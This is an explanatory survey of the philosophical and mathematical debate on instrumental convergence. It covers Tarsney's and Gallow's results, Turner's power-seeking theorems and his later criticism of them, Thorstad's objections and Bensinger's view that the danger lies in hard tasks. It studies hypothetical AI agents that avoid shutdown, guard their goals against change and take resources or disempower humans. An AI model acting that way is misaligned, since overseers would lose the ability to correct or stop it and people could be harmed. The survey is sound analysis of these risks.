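Strict convergence returns if A gives the agent room to adjust the odds in every direction. Some agents are almost indifferent between B and its relabelled copy, and the extra room in A leads some of those who slightly preferred B to choose A instead. Other agents still prefer B. Suppose B gives an 80% chance of the coast and 10% for each of the other places, while A starts with an 80% chance of the mountains and lets the agent adjust the odds by five points. A has more power by this definition, but an agent that cares only about the coast will choose B.

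### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

Each of the four definitions leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no other definition could avoid this and still be even weakly convergent. The proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards.

Suppose the traveller has two options. One is to rule out one of the three places and toss a coin between the other two. The other is to enter a draw that gives a place of the traveller's choice a 3/5 chance and the others 1/5 each. An easy-to-please traveller dislikes one place and is equally happy with the other two, while a hard-to-please traveller likes one place and is equally unhappy with the others.

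| Utilities | Cross one place off | Boost one place |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (0, 1, 1) | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easy-to-please traveller mainly wants to avoid a bad outcome, so it rules out the place that would be bad, while the hard-to-please traveller wants the best chance of the one good outcome, so it makes that place more likely.

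A population in which almost everyone is easy to please can meet Tarsney's three conditions, and so can one in which almost everyone is hard to please, as long as the exceptional place is equally likely to be any of the three places and every other kind of utility function is held by a few agents. Ranking crossing off above boosting will therefore be wrong about one population, and the reverse ranking will be wrong about the other.

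One natural measure of power is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, averaged over every possible set. With the empty set and the set of all three places included, crossing off scores about 0.69 and boosting scores 0.65. The measure correctly predicts the easy-to-please traveller's choice but not the hard-to-please traveller's. To predict such choices, an observer has to know something about where the agents' utility functions came from.

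### Near-absolute power

This limit does not apply to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. With it, both travellers could choose a place they like and get a utility of 1, the highest possible. No expected utility maximizer can prefer another position to absolute power, though it may be indifferent if it can already get everything it wants.

Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities, so near-absolute power is worth almost as much. If the hard-to-please traveller could reach any place with 98% certainty, it would expect 0.98 instead of the 0.6 it gets from boosting. It would accept up to about a 39% risk of an outcome worth 0 to get that ability. The easy-to-please traveller already gets 1 by crossing off the place it dislikes. With 98% certainty it would expect 0.99 if the remaining 2% were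 split equally between the other places, so it would not seek the extra power even if doing so carried no risk.

Tarsney himself makes an exception for near-absolute power, which will tempt most expected utility maximizers unless they already expect to do very well or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. If future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about them. If they live among rivals of similar strength, as people do now, seeking power will usually be risky and may rule out other things they want, such as a quiet life. Knowing that power is useful would then be much less help in predicting what they will do.

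The result therefore applies best to the single, vastly capable system that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Even in that case, Tarsney does not claim to have shown that the system would harm people, because an agent can gain power without taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person's gain in power at least partly reduces another's, and a system with strange goals could easily come into this kind of conflict with humans.

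Tarsney's agents also judge their options only by final outcomes. A real agent might have an aversion to seizing power that outweighed anything it could gain, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that weaker kinds of convergence might still hold, because an observer with no information about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. But developers who train a system to avoid seizing power do have some information about it, even if they can't be sure that the training worked.

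### Gallow's biases

Gallow also asks what an observer could predict about an agent with random desires. He assumes that every possible world has the same expected value to the agent, with values above and below that average equally likely. He also assumes that knowing how much the agent values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others. From this he proves that when choosing between any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one act is protecting itself and the other is letting someone destroy it.

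The apparent conflict with Tarsney's result on survival arises because the two philosophers treat outcomes differently. Tarsney allows different options to lead to the same outcome, so an agent that survives and does nothing can get the same lottery as one that no longer exists. Gallow counts everything the agent might care about as part of the outcome, including which act it chose. An agent might mind being destroyed, or prefer it, even if nothing else in the world changed.

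On Gallow's approach, the traveller may value reaching the coast by ticket differently from reaching it by pass. The ticket leads to one possible world and the pass leads to two. If the values of these three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, each world is equally likely to be the best, so the traveller buys the pass with probability 2/3, compared with 3/4 on Tarsney's approach. The pass still has an advantage because it leads to more outcomes, but it is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the ticket.

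Gallow thinks his approach is the right one for judging the danger, since real agents can care about how they spend their time. A system that wants only to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to dismantle humanity for parts. This is a fair reason not to assume that an agent is indifferent to how it reaches an outcome. But it doesn't by itself justify treating all these values as independent, because under many plausible goals, similar outcomes have similar value.

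Gallow finds three biases even when desires are random. One favours acts that leave less to chance. A single world may have very high or very low utility, but the expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average, so it is usually nearer the middle. Acts with extreme utilities are more likely to be the best or the worst of several. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it could lead to, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with only one possible outcome scores 1, an even chance of two worlds scores about 0.71, and an even chance of three scores about 0.58. If the worlds' utilities come from the same normal distribution, acts with higher scores are more likely to be the best available.

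The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's illustrations, an agent choosing among three acts picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. He proves that the chance of choosing any one of three acts is at least 25%. It is also far from clear that this bias favours the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own thinking may find it harder to predict what it will do next, and a highly disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ceasing to exist.

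A second bias favours choices that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and no other differences, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent will probably wait. This holds for an agent that reconsiders at every step. Gallow finds a similar bias in an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, because most possible plans begin by waiting.

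A liking for further choices is different from a drive to survive, as an example from Gallow shows. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that sticks to a plan is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. An agent that reconsiders at each step is less reckless.

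The remaining bias favours keeping one's desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will later choose between two prizes. If it keeps its present desires, it will pick the prize it now prefers, but if it changes them, it will pick the one its new desires favour. It is in effect comparing the better of two worlds with a third, and if the values of the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better option with probability two-thirds.

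Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He thinks the biases he does find only weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence, because an outcome can be favoured by a bias and still be unlikely. For example, people who pick a number between one and a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either. The biases might not favour catastrophe at all. Removing humans could leave an agent with fewer choices to make, since people tend to force decisions on others, and the attempt could have very unpredictable results.

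One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that comparing two complete plans is the wrong test of instrumental convergence. In the commenter's example, an agent has a million moves, each of which makes a small change to the world. It can spend its first move on better technology, which makes all its later changes ten times larger. Gallow proves that any particular plan that starts with the technology is equally likely to be better or worse than any particular plan that doesn't. But nearly all agents might still have a best plan that starts with the technology, as instrumental convergence predicts. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with a power-seeking move but that such plans may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then suggested a version that removes both biases by leaving nothing to chance and allowing the same number of moves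 after either start.

The commenter is right that Gallow's result about pairs of plans doesn't settle how often the best plan starts by gaining power. But the example works only if the values of possible histories aren't independent of each other, and Gallow assumes they are. If they were independent, every first move would lead to equally many histories and the technology would have no advantage. The technology helps if similar states of the world have similar value, because then an agent that can move the world further is more likely to find a state much better than the present one. Most goals that people could recognize as goals are like this. For example, someone who wants the house at 20 degrees will be nearly as happy with 20.1. For such goals, Gallow's independence assumption understates the value of resources and technology.

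*The Veto Variable* (2026) derives self-preservation from an agent's goal itself, without assuming random desires or a bias across all possible goals. If a goal takes time to complete, shutting the agent down early makes it less likely to achieve the goal. This argument covers many tasks that people would give an AI agent, but it establishes only that shutdown is bad for the task. An agent could still accept shutdown because it cared more about doing what its operators wanted.

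Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on AI risk, accept that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. They suggest assuming more about its environment instead. If people constantly destroyed AI systems, replaced them with newer ones and frustrated most of their goals, desires for survival or power would be more likely to lead to catastrophe. This strengthens the prediction by making it depend on how people treat AI systems as well as how well those systems choose.

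*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives a different reason for scepticism. Bostrom's argument relies on some account of what it means to promote a goal, and the paper argues that existing accounts, including those based on raising the probability of achieving a goal, don't support dangerous convergence. Tarsney doesn't need a separate account of promotion because he compares expected utilities directly, but he still has to assume that agents choose by expected utility.

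### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Tarsney's framework cannot test Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, because Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain its utilities won't change. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a strong form of the usual argument for the claim, according to which an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never take an action that it can predict would change that function.

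A rational agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. If an agent wants only to press a button as often as possible, and each press changes what it wants, it has to change its goal to get any presses at all. But suppose an agent makes ten paperclips today and will make ten more tomorrow if it still wants paperclips. If it switches today to wanting cakes, it will make ten cakes tomorrow instead. Judged by the goal it has today, keeping that goal is better because it yields 20 paperclips rather than 10.

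Southan, Ward and Semler reject this reasoning in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Proponents of instrumental convergence want their claim to cover agents with any ends, so they can rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop its goal without ever violating a requirement of means-rationality.

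In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops, but she no longer has a goal that requires her to continue. There seems to be no day on which she has a goal and fails to take the means to it.

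Many philosophers accept a related idea about rational requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality requires only that the ruler be coherent, whether by killing the rival, giving up the intention to stay in power, or revising the belief that the murder is necessary. If giving up an end is a legitimate way to meet this requirement, it is harder to see why means-rationality would forbid it.

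A critic on the forum LessWrong thinks Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to throw away a means one will need later, but say that "this is not true when the means in question is the goal itself". When the wall is left unpainted, having a blue wall is no longer Marian's goal, so she has not failed to achieve any goal she has.

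The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she decides not to take a necessary means to her end while she still has that end. Her failure to achieve the goal is not what makes her irrational, since people can also fail through bad luck.

The critic's answer is convincing if having a goal includes caring now about what happens later. Other commenters made this point by distinguishing two kinds of agent. The first judges the whole future by its present values, so it scores switching from paperclips to cakes at 10 and keeping its goal at 20. The second judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it scores both options at 20 and has no reason to keep its goal. One commenter noted that the second agent would score even higher by switching immediately to a goal that is very easy to achieve.

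Southan replied in the same discussion that the paper assumes neither kind of agent. The paper does not predict that agents will drop their goals, and it accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. It claims only that an agent that drops a goal need not be irrational. But an agent that maximizes the expected value of a fixed utility function over the whole future is an agent of the first kind. If it gives up its goal while expecting this to make the future worse by its present standard, it has failed to maximize. The timing problem therefore counts against arguments that rely on means-rationality alone, but not against the expected-utility argument for agents that fit its assumptions.

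One commenter expected developers to build AI systems that protect their own values, much as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to commit murder, partly because humans are roughly like that and partly because current models seem to be too. Southan found this plausible but pointed out that it relies on facts about particular systems, while instrumental convergence was supposed to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know. People do, however, let some of their goals change without much resistance, which Byrnes connects with their social motives.

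## The view that it follows from counting options

An agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to permanent shutdown, one to a room with two resting places, and one to a room with three. The agent can move freely inside a room but can't leave it. If it cares almost entirely about the far future, where it finally settles matters most, and it has six places to choose from, counting shutdown.

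An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes might treat all 720 rankings of those six places as equally likely. Shutdown comes first in 120 of them (1/6), a place in the smaller room in 240 (1/3), and a place in the larger room in 360 (1/2). The agent will probably avoid shutdown even if it places no value on survival, because five of the six places it might like best require it to keep running. If there were 999 places besides shutdown, the chance that it would choose shutdown would be one in a thousand.

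On the option-counting account, instrumental convergence occurs because some actions leave more futures open, so they are the better choice for more of the possible goals. The layout of the environment, meaning which states lead to which others and which ones an agent can never leave, explains much of this convergence.

### How the theorems work

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; revised for publication in 2021) gave this account its best-known mathematical form. It models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions the agent can take, and the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible.

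The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. Suppose each room at the junction has a doorway the agent must pass through. A very short-sighted agent compares only shutdown and the two doorways, and if their rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of being best. The larger room gains its advantage only as the agent looks further ahead.

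Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an optimal agent would do on average across many reward functions. They write the measure in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total to a per-step average, which keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 at every step and γ is 0.9, the total is 5. Subtracting the present reward leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5 again.

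If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). Shutdown, which offers no choice, has a POWER of 1/2. The smaller room has 2/3, the larger room has 3/4, and the junction has about 6/7 for a patient agent. An action is power-seeking relative to another if it leads to a state with more POWER.

Tarsney's definitions of power leave many pairs of positions unranked. POWER assigns every state a number, but the number depends on which reward functions are included in the average. If those functions all reward only shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER of any state.

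To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. They call the set of all shuffled versions its orbit. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to the other five resting places. Its orbit has six versions, one for each place that could get the 1. One version favours shutdown, two favour the smaller room and three the larger room. They say "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. The same definition applies to an observer's beliefs about the reward function, which can be shuffled in the same way.

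This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one. An even split is enough, and every version of the goal counts equally, no matter how likely anyone is to build an agent with it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely than others in practice.

Two of the paper's results hold at every discount rate. Both apply when the paths open from one state contain a copy of the paths open from another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states would make the second set of paths part of the first. In that case, the state with more paths has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. An action leading to the larger set of paths is also optimal for at least as many reward functions as one leading to the smaller set, provided the agent can't reach either region by another route.

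The proof pairs each reward function with the one made by swapping the rewards of the two places in the smaller room with those of two places in the larger room. If a reward function makes the smaller room best, the paired function makes the larger room best, and no two functions are paired with the same one. The larger room is therefore best at least as often as the smaller one. It is best more often overall because its third place sometimes has the highest reward, and the swap doesn't change that place's reward.

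Few realistic environments contain exact copies of sets of paths. Turner and colleagues prove a theorem that requires copies only of the places or cycles where an agent could end up, provided the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Since shutdown is a single state with no way out, under most reward functions it is optimal to end up somewhere else whenever there are at least two other places to stay. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. The theorem also implies that a robot will tend not to settle on any particular spot on the floor, though it may still pass through that spot, which it can't do with shutdown.

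An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second move has a 2/3 chance of being optimal. The higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions. POWER averages how well agents do across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

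Keeping options open can also be harmless. The theory suggests that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase, since breaking it would leave fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They caution that their theorems, which cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

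### Agents that are not optimal

Trained AI systems rarely behave optimally, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that they do. It treats an agent's decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or a reward function for training. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if any setting that leads to the first set can be shuffled into one that leads to the second.

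Suppose Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four. Each setting of the utilities that leads to death can be replaced by two that lead to fruit, by swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Turner and Tadepalli prove that when a decision procedure has n such replacements for each setting, and none of them overlap, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set of outcomes as to the smaller one. The earlier theorems guaranteed only "at least as many".

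The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. If its setting is a number from one to six and it dies only when the number is one, it survives under five of the six settings. A procedure that ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always chooses death, since no setting can redirect it. To "seek power" here can mean as little as usually ending up with more options, as the random procedure does. That procedure has no goal, so it isn't pursuing power as a means to anything.

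The result also depends on whether the agent's setting applies to its moves or to their later consequences. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game full of traps, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If the agent chooses by the value it places on each move itself, four-fifths of the settings in an orbit with no ties will make it choose a fatal one. If it chooses by what will be on the screen a thousand steps later, most settings will make it climb down, because a living player can reach many more screens. The environment is the same in both cases, so having many options produces a tendency to survive only in agents that choose by later consequences. Turner and Tadepalli find agents that value the moves themselves less worrying.

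Turner and Tadepalli expect the tendency to grow with ability. DQN, an early deep-learning method for playing Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli describe a better method that can explore three more rooms. If it stays in the first room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two values will make it leave to find a sword. They argue that today's agents may accept shutdown only because the agents can't carry out the complicated plans needed to avoid it.

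To extend this to real systems, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár later adapted the theorems to trained agents.

### Resources and a divided universe

An older model, from *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), deals with resources directly. It divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent allocates its resources among them. The allocation determines which actions the agent can take in each region, and those actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

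Suppose an agent cares about region A but is indifferent to what happens in region B, where people live. Building solar panels in B would use 10 units of energy and eventually return 15. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan that returns at least as much as it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that if the agent has enough spare resources to carry out the plan, doing so can't lower its utility, because its work in A continues as before and changes in B don't matter to it. If it can use the 5 extra units to improve A, leaving B alone is strictly worse for it than building the panels.

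This answers the suggestion that a powerful AI system would leave people alone because it had no interest in them. An indifferent agent has no reason to spare a region that contains something useful. It might trade with the inhabitants, but only while trade gained it more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that even an agent that places some value on the state of the human region might interfere with it.

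Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) admit that their theorems are not difficult and may seem trivial to readers who already accept Omohundro's argument. Much of the conclusion follows from the agent's indifference to people's welfare. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this kind of conclusion depends on how the agent trades one value against another, and only loosely on instrumental convergence. An agent that gives people's welfare no weight will sacrifice it for a small gain elsewhere. The model doesn't show how likely developers are to build such an agent.

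In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. Turner has described a universe without even that link. Someone gives an AI system a utility function, and from then on the AI is in one half of the universe, people are in the other, and neither half can affect the other. The AI and the people each value the two halves separately and add up the results. If the AI chooses actions for their effects, it has no reason to seek power over people, because it cannot affect them.

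The AI in this example could still have a terrible goal and fill its own half with things that people would hate. But a bad goal gives it no reason to disempower anyone unless it shares a world with them and their resources or actions affect how well it can achieve that goal. More ordinary differences in circumstances also matter. Someone who has to get to a random place on Earth will usually start by driving to an airport, but someone with a private jet that can take off and land anywhere will not.

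### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics for the sake of argument but raises three objections to using Turner's theorems as evidence of catastrophic risk. The first is that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the danger depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which agents go as far as disempowering humanity. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try to do so.

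Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can and stop people from using those resources against it. He replies with Gallow's point that removing people might leave an agent with fewer options. An agent can also value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the agents in the theorems seek POWER. But having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

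An agent that wants to avoid shutdown could have a reason to disempower people if they kept trying to switch it off and it had no gentler way to stop them. Thorstad accepts that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. That requires an agent to care more about what it could do by staying on than about the harm of disempowering people, and the theorems don't establish this.

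Thorstad's second objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states in one step, but it can never leave. Suppose Dreamland replaces shutdown at the junction and has 95 states, and the agent counts a different number of sheep in each. There are now 100 resting places, and Dreamland contains an agent's favourite 95% of the time. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown now implies that nearly all agents will enter Dreamland.

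Defenders of the theorems could accept this conclusion, but that would mean there is a simple way to make most agents harmless. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting 40 sheep and counting 41, and would treat Dreamland much like shutdown. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it undermines the original argument, because if 95 similar states can count as one, we can't predict what an agent will do from the number of states alone.

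The reply can be extended to save part of the argument. Most goals that people would recognize as goals depend more on the state of the outside world than on sheep counts, so acting in the world offers more options that matter to the agent. This is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorems shuffle rewards without regard to what the states contain in order to avoid such assumptions.

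Thorstad's third objection, which he calls "motivational inertness", is that an agent acts on the values it has, and facts about how it would act with shuffled values don't motivate it. He illustrates this with an eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues' paper. The table's top row gives an agent's actual values, and each of the two rows below gives a shuffled version in which shutdown swaps values with one other state.

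| | Shutdown | Start | Left door | Left 1 | Left 2 | Right door | Right 1 | Right 2 | A patient agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Shutdown |
| Swap with Right 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | The right room |
| Swap with Left 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The left room |

The agent gets a reward of 3 at every step by shutting down and at most 2 by going anywhere else, so it shuts down. Only one in eight of the possible rearrangements of the rewards leaves the 3 on shutdown, and most of the others make the agent avoid shutdown. This matters only if the agent has its actual values by luck, meaning that slightly different training could easily have produced one of the other rearrangements. Turner's model doesn't include training, so it can't support that claim.

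Thorstad makes the same point about people. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having those values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime his favourite. Listing more crimes increases the number of bad arrangements without making him more likely to commit a crime.

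He is right that counting arrangements doesn't give a probability. But his comparison works because we already know that most people grow up with a strong preference for helping old ladies over robbing them. The two sides disagree partly about whether training gives AI systems similarly dependable values. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad argues that a model that ignores designers' choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues had already noted that designers try to specify good reward functions, but said that bad ones may be hard to avoid.

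Turner once tried to support that reply with an argument about simplicity. Suppose training favours goals that a short computer program can describe. Adding a short instruction, "swap these states", to a program that describes a goal favouring shutdown makes it describe one favouring staying on. Simple goals therefore can't all be safe. But in this model, each extra bit halves a program's probability. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the argument shows only that goals favouring staying on are at least about a millionth as likely as those favouring shutdown, though the true ratio could be much higher.

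### Turner's change of mind

Turner has since sharply criticized his own theorems. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems" because of the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. He also called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers as examples.

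He was mainly criticising a similar argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers because more possible systems scheme than don't. He quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network trained to add four-digit numbers on a sample of sums. Such networks learn to add, even though almost every function that fits the sample gives wrong answers to the remaining sums and a counting argument therefore implies that they will fail. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so the number of functions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind a network will learn.

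This gives experimental support to Thorstad's third objection, that training does not pick at random from everything that fits. It doesn't follow that training favours safe goals. Turner said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act as autonomous agents. A commenter asked about training an AI system for a very long time on the results it achieves in many environments, until it learns to pursue outcomes in general. Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea and was more dangerous than training a language model on text, though it wasn't obvious to him that it would lead to catastrophe by default.

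Turner also changed his mind about whether optimal policies were worth studying. In an earlier forum discussion, a critic had argued that optimal behaviour is too far from real behaviour to be informative. For example, the critic said, the best design for human reproductive success might be a baby born with a vast store of knowledge, but this wouldn't help anyone predict what people do. Turner replied that optimal agents were a useful simplification, like a physicist's spherical cow, and that one could add realistic details afterwards. He later returned to the discussion to say that the critic had been right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

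Turner still thinks one can learn something interesting from the theorems about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". That is, a trained system might contain a planner that represents possible outcomes in its own way and ranks them. The theorems would then describe which plans most possible rankings of those outcomes favour, whatever reward function the developers used. To predict what a particular system will do, one would still need to know whether training has given it such a planner and which rankings training makes likely.

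## The view that it lies in hard tasks, and the reply that it depends on the agent

Turner counted goals in his theorems, but Rob Bensinger, writing for MIRI in 2023, fixed a single, very difficult goal and asked what most plans for achieving it would involve.

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger uses "plan" for a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a state that is very hard to reach. His example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain as software). Bensinger thinks that if someone picked a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve this, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

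The task is so hard that a successful plan would usually have to develop knowledge and technology that could be used for many other dangerous things. The plan would also be more likely to work if it gathered as many resources as possible and eliminated threats. Bensinger counts people as both, since their bodies and food are resources and they could build a rival superintelligence. He concludes that the danger lies "in the task itself" and not in anything peculiar to agents. Zack M. Davis, whom Turner quotes, similarly calls instrumental convergence a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology.

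Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but thinks they are a small minority. Weighting plans by length helps explain why. Suppose each extra bit halves a plan's weight, and every dangerous plan has one safe counterpart that is ten bits longer because it must include instructions for leaving people unharmed. The safe plans would then have about a thousandth of the total weight of the dangerous ones.

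Nobody builds AI systems by drawing plans at random, so Bensinger's argument also relies on his view that current machine learning will produce systems whose plans resemble random ones more than they resemble the plans of brilliant humans. He expects this even of systems that learn by imitating people, because a system can model people without being like them. He thinks humans avoid most of the dangerous plans because of complicated machinery in the brain, which developers would have to copy in detail or replace with something else that works.

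### Turner's reply

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner points out that Bensinger's claim differs from Bostrom's, which is about most goals. Bensinger says that most plans that succeed at one hard goal are dangerous, a claim Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

Turner thinks both depend on how the agent chooses. He imagines someone standing in a long hallway for a few minutes, with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other. Each room has a one-way door. The building makes it impossible for anyone to eat both fruits, but it doesn't determine which room the person enters, or whether they stay in the hallway.

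The same holds for dangerous plans. Suppose the most promising plan for a project has a 90% chance of success but endangers people, while the best safe plan has a 60% chance. An agent that considers only the chance of success picks the dangerous plan, while one that first rules out dangerous plans picks the safe one and gives up 30 percentage points. Turner calls this loss the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but whether the agent accepts the loss depends on how it chooses between plans.

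If no safe plan could succeed, as in Turner's example of torturing everyone forever, the danger would lie in the task. If safe plans were as good and as easy to find as dangerous ones, any danger would come from the agent. Bensinger and Davis are discussing tasks between these extremes, where safe plans exist but are rare or less likely to work.

Turner also argues that a random draw weighted by length assumes something about how an AI system chooses. An agent that hates lying will choose a different plan from one that hates people, even if both succeed. His theorem with Tadepalli likewise covers only certain ways of turning goals into choices. He leaves open a weaker claim, that training a system hard for success will by default produce one that picks dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them.

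Bensinger's position is closer to this reply than his slogan suggests, because he concedes that the agent matters. He says that a safe system would need machinery that draws from a much narrower range of plans but can still succeed at something very difficult. He doubts that developers know how to build such an agent.

### Whether the count of plans is still a good first explanation

A commenter on *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* thought that Turner had answered a strong empirical claim with a weak logical one. The commenter imagined two equal gas containers with an open sliding door between them. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the gas on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% on the left is about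 14% with 100 particles and under 0.1% with 1,000, and a real container holds vastly more particles than that.

In principle, a device could track the particles and open and shut the door so that they passed in only one direction. The explanation still works for someone who just closes the door. The commenter argued that, similarly, a developer could in principle build an AI system that picks one of the rare safe plans, but the rarity of such plans might still be a good first explanation of why real attempts would go badly. The commenter claimed only that Turner hadn't shown the two cases are different, without claiming to know whether they are alike.

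Turner answered that it is still wrong to blame the space of plans rather than the way people generate plans from it. He added that the agent's psychology matters more for some tasks than others, depending on the alignment tax. The commenter partly agreed but thought it fair to blame the space as a first approximation, as people do with the gas.

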